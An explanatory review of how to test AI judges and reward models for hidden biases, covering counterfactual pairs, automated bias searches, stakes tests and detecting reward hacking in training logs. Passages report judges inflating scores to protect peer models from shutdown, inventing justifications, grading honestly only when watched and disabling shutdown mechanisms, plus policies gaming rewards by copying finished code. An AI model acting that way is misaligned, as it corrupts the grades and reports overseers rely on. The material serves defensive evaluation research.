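A test can vary a feature only if somebody has thought of it. Existing test suites start from a list of biases, such as the twelve in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which include length, position and sentiment. A judge can pass all twelve tests and still have a bias that is not on the list. Adding a test for that bias would still leave untested any others that nobody has thought of.

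Removing a known bias can make an unlisted one more important. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model on the scores of a reward model, with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty, and a tester who checked only length would have missed both.

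Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the problem to another feature. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The difference appears only in the new answers a model writes after training on the corrected scores. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell the two apart.

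Even after naming a feature, a tester can't tell from the scores alone whether it deserves credit. The tester needs information from outside the judge, and there are several ways to get it.

### Known-answer items

The most direct way is to give the judge items whose correct grades people have already settled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to use such items to correct a judge that marks answers as right or wrong. The tester estimates two rates from the known-answer items:

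- q₁, the share of right answers that the judge accepts
- q₀, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects

If the judge accepts a share p of the new answers, the estimated share that is really right is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In one of their examples, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If it accepts 66% of a model's answers, the model's corrected accuracy is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60, or 60%. The same judge would accept 84% of the answers from a model that is right 90% of the time. Its acceptance rates therefore overstate the weaker model's accuracy by 6 points and understate the stronger model's by 6, which shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 18.

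The correction is only as precise as the estimates of the two rates. With 100 right and 100 wrong known-answer items, the 95% confidence interval around the 60% extends about 8 points each way, no matter how many new answers the judge has scored. Narrowing it to 5 points each way takes about 560 known-answer items in total.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the known ones, which may not be true of a biased judge. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of all right answers, but also 10% of short wrong answers and 50% of long wrong ones. One model writes short answers and another writes long ones, and each is right 60% of the time. The judge accepts 58% of the short answers and 74% of the long ones. If all the known-answer items are short, the corrected figures are 60% and 80%, so the model that writes long answers appears 20 points better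 even though the two are equally accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using the same known-answer items for several models without a justification.

Known-answer items can also hide a bias if the feature the judge favors correlates with the correct grade. Chen and colleagues predicted 55–67% of the correct verdicts in five public collections from the surface form of the answers alone, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. In one part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the designers tried to prevent this by making sure the better answer was never the longer one, so choosing the shorter answer gives the correct verdict on 59.7% of pairs. A judge that simply prefers short answers would score better than chance there.

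A tester can avoid this by choosing items in which the suspected feature is equally common among good and bad answers, then comparing the error rates for answers with and without it. This method also works only for features the tester has thought of.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of two answers to the same question that differ, as nearly as possible, in one feature only. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measure the effect of a feature by the average uplift over many pairs:

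average uplift = average of (score with the feature − score without it)

Suppose a tester adds self-praise to 100 answers and the average score rises from 6.1 to 7.4, an uplift of 1.3. If self-praise makes no difference to quality, the judge's bias is 1.3 points. If people think it makes an answer half a point worse, the bias is 1.8 points. The tester can calculate the uplift from the judge's scores but needs another source for the effect on quality.

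*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of four reward models and three general-purpose judges with those of people. The researchers created 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the human verdict.

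A model that rewrites an answer to add jargon may also change its tone or fix a mistake. To limit this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had the model rewrite each answer twice, first adding a feature such as jargon and then removing it. They compared the two rewrites, so that the model had rewritten both versions.

The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. The reward models chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, but people chose it in only 20.9%. Because 47.5% is close to half, a tester without the human verdicts would have concluded that the reward models had no bias towards jargon.

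By contrast, the reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, so the high rate doesn't by itself show a severe bias. On sycophancy, the reward models' overall preference was also close to people's, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of individual pairs, so an overall match can still hide disagreement about particular answers.

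Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on examples in which an answer with the unwanted feature always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for structure and sycophancy, because the models had not favoured these features more than people did. Correcting a preference can therefore make a judge worse if developers don't first check whether people share it.

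### Searching for unnamed features

People have to choose which features a counterfactual test checks, so the test is still limited to a fixed list. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had language models propose the features instead.

1. Choose a topic, such as requests for help with Python code, and have a language model write many user questions about it.
2. Collect answers from several models and score them with the reward model under test.
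3. Show the answers and scores to a language model and ask which features are more common in the high-scoring answers. The prompt doesn't mention bias, because the model might then just list the biases it has read about.
4. Create counterfactual pairs for each proposed feature. Measure the reward model's average uplift, and have a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose the better answer in each pair.
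5. Keep the features that the reward model likes most and Claude likes least. Ask a language model for variations on them and go back to step 4.
6. Check the surviving features on new questions, with three different models doing the rewriting, in case one model's habits caused the effect.

The search counts a feature as a bias if the uplift is positive and Claude prefers the answer with the feature in fewer than half of the pairs. People then discard duplicates and any feature that seems harmless.

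Wang and colleagues applied it to Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2. The search produced 17 candidates in 7 of 20 topics. In a final test on unseen questions, ten had a significant effect on both the reward model and Claude.

The oddest discovery was that the reward model often preferred answers with three spaces between words. The search reached this feature in several steps, on questions about the assistant's political opinions, after one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typing error:

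| Feature | Average uplift | Claude preferred the answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| Small spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

Probably no one would put triple spaces on a list of biases to test. The preference appeared in most, but not all, of the conversational topics.

The search found a more harmful bias on questions about events that had never happened, where the reward model gave higher rewards to answers with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader bias toward invented details and tested for it directly. Adding plausible false details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although Claude chose those answers in only 15.6% of pairs. A feature that the search finds may therefore be a special case of a wider bias, and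 a person is needed to recognize this.

### Testing the search with planted biases

An automated search for biases may miss many more than it finds. To estimate how many it misses, Wang and colleagues planted three biases in a reward model by adding a fixed bonus to its score for responses that opened with a word such as "Sure", used section headers or used lists. They also added random noise.

The language model could propose the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when the feature was present in many of the sampled answers and absent from many others. If hardly any answers open with "Sure", for example, there are few to compare with the rest. This test covered only the first round of proposals, with ten trials per setting, so it doesn't give a detection rate for the whole search. It does suggest that the search is likely to miss biases for features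 that are rare in ordinary answers, though later rounds may find some of them, as they did with triple spaces.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests a similar complete search, which looks for biases that a model does not mention in its reasoning. The researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain groups of cases and either to hide the preference or to state it openly. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%), identified the direction of each correctly, and excluded all the openly stated ones, as it should. This is encouraging, but a bias that comes from a prompt may be easier to detect than one acquired in training.

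He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a model to explain a reward model's preferences. Given two answers with different rewards, the explainer proposes features that might account for the difference. A language model then adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation succeeds if the lower reward rises and the higher one falls, and the explainer learns from the successes. In one experiment, training raised the explainer's success rate from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o.

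He and colleagues examined 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B and identified six possible biases, including padding, polished language and an assertive tone. One of their illustrations changes only "can expect" to "should expect". When they retrained the model to resist these features, its score on a reward-hacking test rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the biases accounts for only 2.5 points of the 8.5-point gain.

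### What a second judge costs

Both searches depend on other AI models to determine what counts as a bias. Wang and colleagues use Claude to make the comparison and have people check the results. In the search by He and colleagues, GPT-5.5 filters the candidates, and other GPT models rewrite and evaluate the answers.

The main limitation is that the search can't find a bias that the reward model and Claude share. If both like a bad feature, Claude prefers the answers with it, so the search doesn't count the feature as a bias. The search could easily miss sycophancy for this reason. In the experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the three general-purpose judges preferred the sycophantic answer in about 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. A search that used one of those judges as its standard would probably have treated that preference as legitimate.

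Models from different companies share errors. Zhang and colleagues found 159 questions on which both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently wrong, about 3.5 times as many as expected if the two models erred independently. Some questions are harder than others, which explains part of the overlap, but the overlap is a problem whatever its cause.

Using a second judge to filter test pairs can also remove evidence of a bias before the test begins. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* added biased features to the worse answer in each pair, then discarded the pair if Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with the original human verdict. This removes pairs in which the rewriting accidentally improved the answer, but it also removes pairs in which the added feature fooled Gemini, which would reveal a bias that Gemini shares with the judge under test.

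Calls to Claude were the largest expense for Wang and colleagues, so they tested only one family of reward models.

Test items with known answers can replace the second judge's preferences. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) started with seven known biases and used a language model to propose more from a judge's explanations of its own mistakes. To test each proposal, the model added the feature the judge was thought to favor to the wrong answers in JudgeBench, where the correct verdicts are objective. If the judge then made more errors, the proposal counted as a bias. The search found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small judges.

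Those totals are probably too high. Lai and colleagues counted a feature as a bias if it raised the error rate at all, and a feature with no effect would do that by chance about half the time. The judge with 48 biases was also the weakest, with an error rate of 48.6% with no feature added, so it was almost guessing. The model that rewrote the wrong answers was larger than any of the judges, and its rewriting may have made the answers more convincing whatever feature it added. Lai and colleagues checked that extra length and altered answers did not explain the results. A stricter test would also rewrite the wrong answers without adding a feature, and count a bias only if errors rose clearly above that baseline.

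## Judges that misgrade only in some conditions

A conditionally corrupted judge misgrades only when the answer or the grading situation meets some condition. Someone who controls a judge's training can plant such a condition on purpose.

Average scores and overall accuracy both hide this fault. Suppose a judge scores correctly except on one answer in 1,000, where it adds three points. Its average score rises by 0.003 points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the average over 3,000 answers is 0.027, nine times the shift. For accuracy, suppose the judge is normally wrong on 2% of answers. It then makes about 60 mistakes in 3,000, give or take eight, and the fault adds only three more, though those three could be the most dangerous answers in the set.

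*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) argues that a judge can agree well with people overall and still lead to poor decisions, because the material being judged and the consequences of errors differ between the test and real use. Conversely, it warns that pooled results can make a rare failure look like a general property of the judge. Reporting results separately for each condition avoids both problems, but only if the tester knows what the conditions are.

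### How many random checks it takes

If the condition holds for a share p of the items, the probability that n random checks all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a condition that holds in one item per 1,000, this gives:

| Random checks | Chance of missing the condition entirely |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

If a fraction p of items meet the condition, the tester must check about 3/p items for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the judge misgrades only half of the items that meet the condition, the tester needs about twice as many checks for the same chance of catching an error. The tester also needs the correct grade for every item checked, and must then notice what three of the 63 mistakes have in common.

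The p in the formula is the condition's share of the test set, which may differ from its share in real use. If the condition never occurs in the test set, p is zero and the chance of missing it is 100%, however many items the tester checks. For example, a notice about shutdown might appear in a company's own instructions to the judge but in no public benchmark.

Creating the condition takes much less testing than waiting for it to occur. If a judge misgrades 80% of the items that meet the condition, three such items will all get correct grades only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But the tester has to guess the condition, and many guesses will produce false alarms. Testing fifty guesses at the 5% level would flag an uncorrupted judge 2.5 times on average.

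*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) uses a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons, and requires a shift of at least half a point on a 10-point scale. Some odd conditions still met both criteria, including a patient's remark that Mercury was in retrograde and a note that the grader's boss had written the essay.

### Judges that protect the model they grade

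One condition worth testing is whether the grade has consequences for the model being graded. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models could act to save another model from shutdown, although nobody had asked them to. In some, the model was a judge whose honest grade would have led to the other model's shutdown. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that judges raised the scores of underperforming models to keep them above the shutdown threshold. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct.

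The striking percentages in the news coverage measure behavior other than grading. Kahn's figure of 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, for example, is how often the model disabled a shutdown mechanism. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown instead of inflating scores, so a tester should count missing verdicts as well as wrong ones.

Other researchers repeated the experiments with five of the models. The effect was mostly in the same direction, but the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. They also found that the effect did not differ significantly when a low score would get a human employee fired instead. The inflated scores may therefore reflect a general reluctance to cause harm rather than special loyalty to other AI models.

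Newer models show related behaviour. Anthropic's July 2026 case studies of models such as GPT-5.5 include an agent that mislabelled a transcript.

### The stakes test

The stakes test checks for this fault by having the judge grade identical work with and without a stated consequence. It is an invariance test that changes the situation and leaves the answer alone. If a score is the sum of true quality, bias and noise, the quality is the same both times and cancels out:

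score with the notice − score without it = change in bias + noise

The tester therefore doesn't need to know the correct grade. An honest judge's grade differences should average zero, unless consequences are part of the criterion.

A simple comparison can still mislead, because any extra sentence in the prompt might change the scores. A better design uses three notices of similar length. One is neutral, one says that low scores lead to shutdown, and one says that high scores do. These made-up pass rates show why the reversed notice is useful:

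| Notice | Judge that protects the model | Judge that is lenient whenever stakes are high |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 60% |
| Low scores lead to shutdown | 70% | 70% |
| High scores lead to shutdown | 50% | 70% |

Both judges are corrupted, but the tester can distinguish them only by using the reversed notice. The tester should also repeat the neutral version to measure ordinary noise. The test should include many borderline answers, because a small bias will rarely change the verdict on a clear-cut one.

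Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, ran a simpler version. Three judges labelled 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe, first with no consequence stated and then with each of three notices. Low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. The largest effects were on subtly harmful responses. These are the shares that each judge called unsafe among 150 such responses to prompts from HarmBench:

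| Judge | No notice | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

(Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 have the same figures in three columns, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

Qwen labeled 58 responses unsafe without a notice and 49 with the retraining notice. If nine verdicts changed to safe and none changed to unsafe, a split that uneven would occur by chance 0.4% of the time. Any changes to unsafe would weaken the evidence.

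Gupta and colleagues conclude that all three judges consistently became more lenient, but the effect was much less regular on the second safety benchmark, WildGuard. There, Qwen's verdicts on subtly harmful responses stayed the same or became slightly stricter. The paper's summary gives average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two benchmarks, but recalculating from its detailed results gives only 0.3 to 2.6.

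The cause is also unclear. The version without a notice had no neutral sentence in its place, and nobody repeated it to measure noise, although DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature that makes its verdicts vary. A high score helps the graded model under all three notices, so a judge that favours the model would be lenient every time, as would one that grows more lenient at any mention of stakes. Either tendency would explain why the deployment notice made judges more lenient, a result the researchers call a paradox because they expected the notice to make judges stricter.

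The paper also reports that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning never mentioned the consequences in 4,560 judgments. This comes from a search for keywords including "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Such words should turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, whatever the judge thinks about the notice. A count of zero is therefore suspicious, and the search may not have worked. In the peer-preservation experiments, by contrast, some models believed nobody would read their scratch pads and wrote openly there about saving their peers.

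Stakes can also affect numbers outside grading. *Value leakage* discusses models whose numerical estimates shifted when the estimate decided whether a donation went to a good cause or a bad one, even though the user asked for the most accurate figure. A model might do this to please the user, which is another reason to reverse the consequence.

### Hiding the condition from the judge

The same paired comparison works for other information that should not affect a grade. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers with and without the comments that other AI agents had made before the final answer. Seeing the comments raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'. An average over all the judges could hide this effect, so the researchers recommend reporting each judge's results separately.

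In clinical trials, the doctors who assess patients often don't know who received the treatment. A developer can likewise blind a judge by removing mentions of consequences and names from its prompt. *Self-attribution bias* gives some reason to expect this to help. Models rated work more leniently when the prompt presented it as their own, but showed little leniency towards their own work without that cue. However, blinding prevents a fault without detecting it, and it fails if the judge can infer the hidden fact.

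### Judges that behave well when watched

Kahn reports that some judges graded accurately when they thought people were monitoring them and inflated scores when they thought nobody was. An open test contains no items that such a judge thinks are unmonitored, so p is zero and a larger test will not help.

Models can often recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The transcripts were chats and agents' work, so the figures may not hold for grading requests, which can look the same in a test and in production. The models were also asked directly, so the results don't show that they would consider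 whether they were seeing a test unprompted.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it appeared to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the episodes that arouse suspicion may also have more obvious hazards. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

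A tester can check a judge by mixing known-answer items into its ordinary work and giving it the same items in an open test. Suppose 300 items appear in both settings, and the judge misgrades 28 only in its ordinary work and 10 only in the open test. A split at least that uneven would occur about 0.5% of the time if the setting made no difference.

The hidden items must look like real work. Li and colleagues found that which model had written the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations were rated. The tester should therefore take hidden items from the models that the judge normally grades. If the judge recognises them anyway, the two error rates will match and the test will miss the fault.

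### Two clusters of answers

A tester who cannot guess the condition can look for traces of it in the scores. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied a model that, on some prompts, wrote both good answers that kept mentioning AI and poor answers that did not. A reward model trained on comparisons of these answers learned to favour mentions of AI as well as quality. When two answers were otherwise similar, 76.9% of the time it preferred the one that mentioned AI.

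Their detection method checks one prompt at a time.

1. Collect 512 answers to the prompt and score them with the reward model.
2. Turn each answer into a list of numbers by recording a language model's internal activity at the end of the answer.
3. Divide the answers into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half. Use 256 answers to find the direction in the numbers that best separates the two halves.
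4. Place the other 256 answers along that direction and apply the dip test, which measures whether they form a single hump. A p-value below 0.01 flags the prompt.

Using fresh answers in the last step matters, because a direction fitted to the same answers could separate them by luck.

The method flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered model and two of 200 for an ordinary one, which is the 1% expected by chance. It was less good at finding the affected prompts. The AUROC was 0.74, so a randomly chosen affected prompt looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaffected one 74% of the time. That is better than guessing, but it does not say how many flags are right. The reported precision of 44% and recall of 56% imply roughly these counts:

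| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected prompts | 22 | 17 | 39 |
| Other prompts | 28 | 133 | 161 |

Hahm and colleagues give the false positive rate as 56%, but this is the share of flags that were wrong (28 of 50). The method flagged 28 of the 161 unaffected prompts, or 17%. About a fifth of all the prompts were affected. If only 1% had been affected, about 3% of the flags would have been right.

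The researchers also looked for wording that the flagged prompts shared. The phrase that marked the affected prompts was the most common two-word phrase, with 28 occurrences, but it was only slightly ahead of "of the" (27) and "in the" (26). Comparing flagged prompts with unflagged ones would be a better way to find the condition.

Two clusters of scores do not prove misgrading. A hard arithmetic question may produce right and wrong answers with little in between, and an uncorrupted judge should score them differently. The method can also miss a corrupted judge. If a condition in the prompt adds three points to every answer, all the scores rise together and form no second cluster.

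Forensic tests for mixed data also have difficulty identifying causes. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) analysed the marks of 59 economics students whose average fell from 95.7 on a take-home midterm to 48.8 on a supervised final. The correlation between the two marks was only 0.06, whereas a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.7 would be expected if the drop had an innocent explanation, such as exam nerves or a harder final.

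Topaz and Bahl fitted a model that treats the class as a mixture of students whose midterm and final marks are linked by ability and students whose marks are unrelated. The data fit well even when all students were assumed to be of the second kind. Either AI assistance on the midterm or a final on substantially different material could have broken the link. The model could not identify who had cheated, if anyone had, or reliably estimate how many had.

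After finding two clusters, someone testing a judge can use counterfactual pairs to check whether the feature that distinguishes the higher-scoring answers causes their higher scores.

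## Checking a judge while a model trains on its scores

A small bias in a judge may do little harm in a single evaluation, where it changes the scores of existing answers. It may do a lot of harm in training, because the scores change the policy that writes the next answers, and the feature the judge favours becomes more common. The judge's errors can therefore multiply even if the judge never changes.

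### How training amplifies a small bias

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 1 and adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that praises itself. A self-praising answer that deserves 0.3 gets 0.8, so it outscores a better answer that doesn't praise itself and gets the 0.6 it deserves.

The table below shows that answer in a group of eight. The push is the value the training program calculates for each answer, and a positive push makes similar answers more likely.

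| Answers | Deserved score | Push from an honest judge | Push from the biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good ones | 0.6 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Two fair ones | 0.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Two weak ones | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| One poor one | 0.3 | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| One poor one with self-praise | 0.3 | −1.3 | +2.0 |

One of the two worst answers now gets the strongest push in the group, and the push towards the best answers falls by more than half.

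In the next round the policy praises itself slightly more often, and the judge rewards it again. A simple model of this growth multiplies the odds of self-praise by a fixed factor g in each round:

odds after t rounds = starting odds × gᵗ

If 1% of answers praise themselves at the start and g is 1.1, the bias grows as follows:

| Rounds | Answers with self-praise | Average score inflated by |
|---|---|---|
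| 0 | 1% | 0.005 |
| 24 | 9% | 0.045 |
| 48 | 49% | 0.25 |
| 72 | 91% | 0.45 |

Real policies won't follow this curve exactly, but it shows how a judge can pass a check before training, with an inflation of 0.005 that is too small to notice, and still do serious damage. Conversely, a bias towards something the policy never writes has no effect, because training can only reinforce answers that the policy produces.

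*Maco-RL* (2026) reports measurements of a similar process, in which models that were supposed to write code sometimes copied the finished version from files left on the machine. In one early training run, they did this in 12.33% of all attempts on one set of tasks, but in 42.84% of rewarded attempts. Attempts that copied the code were therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as those that did not.

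### The goblin case

The best-documented case from a commercial model is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

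The creatures became much more common a few months later with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

The Nerdy instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

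OpenAI does not report the number of datasets, but the arithmetic behind the GRIM test shows that there were at least 21, the smallest number that can give 76.2% (16 out of 21). If the reward were equally likely to be higher or lower for creatures in each dataset, it would be higher in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage would be even less likely with more datasets.

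The comparison was less controlled than a test with counterfactual pairs. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness, so some of the higher scores may have been deserved. Editing the goblin out of an answer and scoring it again would have isolated the effect of the word. OpenAI also does not say whether an AI judge produced the reward, although the error has the form of a consistent bias.

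OpenAI rewarded the habit only in training with the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of the creatures rose there, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI also reused model outputs as examples for later models to imitate. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

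OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

No benchmark score fell and no training measure jumped, so the usual monitoring did not detect the problem. Goblins in a model's answers are also easy to notice, whereas a reward that slightly favoured overconfident medical advice could make such advice spread in the same way without anyone reporting it.

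### Planted biases and their cost

OpenAI had to work backwards from a symptom to its cause. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues, whose judges with planted biases appeared earlier, started from a known cause instead, using a test environment named CHERRL. The policy trains on an ordinary judge's score from 0 to 1, plus a planted bonus of 0.5 when a second judge detects the favoured feature. The researchers can also see the clean score, without the bonus.

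The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and used the larger Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They planted four preferences in each of two training sets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

They dated its onset to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of highest-scoring answers with the favoured feature both reached set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, ranging from 0.08 to 0.12 for the bonus and from 15% to 30% for the share, and took the most common result. Because the full bonus is 0.5, an average of 0.08 means that about one answer in six already has the feature, so the measured onset comes well after the habit has begun.

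The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means good answers had the feature more often than bad ones. The last column gives the trained policy's score on IFBench (a test of following instructions) for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench for the others.

| Training set | Favoured feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Ability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
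| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | no hacking | – | – |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Layout | no hacking | – | – |

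Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy finds a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tends to accompany good answers, because rewarding good answers then makes the feature more common too. The pattern in the table fits, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across six runs, but with so few runs, unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The researchers suspect that the two other runs showed no hacking because the policy rarely wrote the favoured feature, and that longer training might have changed this.

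How fast a habit spreads after onset seems to depend more on how easily the policy can produce it than on the size of the bonus. When simply asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. In the layout run, the feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the top answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Even a bonus that looks negligible can therefore do damage if training lasts long enough.

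The hacked policies lost ability to different degrees. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with an unbiased judge raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. All three hacked VerInstruct policies ended below the untrained model, as did the self-praising HealthBench policy. The other two HealthBench policies kept a small part of the improvement seen with the unbiased judge. Each setting had only one run, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

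Another benchmark, Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge to compare answers, gave misleading results. The VerInstruct policy trained to praise itself scored 10.5, while the policy trained with the unbiased judge scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge happens to reward some of the habits that the biased judge rewarded.

### Finding the onset from the logs

Ordinary developers have no clean score, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could find the onset from the training logs. The agent saw each step's prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It could read samples, count words and run its own programs. The table compares its estimates with those of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and of a simple monitor that read three answers and their reasoning at each of 16 fixed steps:

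| Run | Reference onset | Detection agent | Claude Code with Opus | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| HealthBench, blessings | 68 | 75 | 90 | no alarm |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 86 | 110 | no alarm |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 450 | no alarm |

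The detection agent was off by 20 steps on average and Claude Code by 46. The simple monitor used the same underlying model as the detection agent, so its three misses probably come from its method rather than the model. A polite closing sentence looks harmless in one answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in nearly all the late answers and few of the early ones.

In its successful runs, the agent first sampled steps from the whole log, then guessed at a shortcut, measured how common it was at several steps, and searched more closely where it became more common. A person can do the same. Comparing only the first and last steps is not enough. In one trial during development, an agent that did so put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

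These results do not show how the agent would perform as an alarm. Hacking occurred in all six runs, so a detector that always raised the alarm would also have caught every case. The researchers also had two runs without hacking, and training runs with an unbiased judge, but did not use them to measure false positives. The agent read complete logs, including steps long after the hacking began, which a developer watching live training would not have.

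The agent was better at finding when the hacking began than at explaining it. In the HealthBench self-praise run, one version found the start to within one step but attributed the change to a formatting template, so a developer who trusted that explanation would have fixed the wrong thing.

### Errors about a kind of question

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that errors in a judge's scores spread to new questions only when the policy can recognise a pattern in them.

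In 814 training runs, small models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They received a reward of 1 for an answer the judge accepted as correct, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". In one experiment, the judge accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions, because the models had memorised wrong answers that it accepted. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, as expected by chance.

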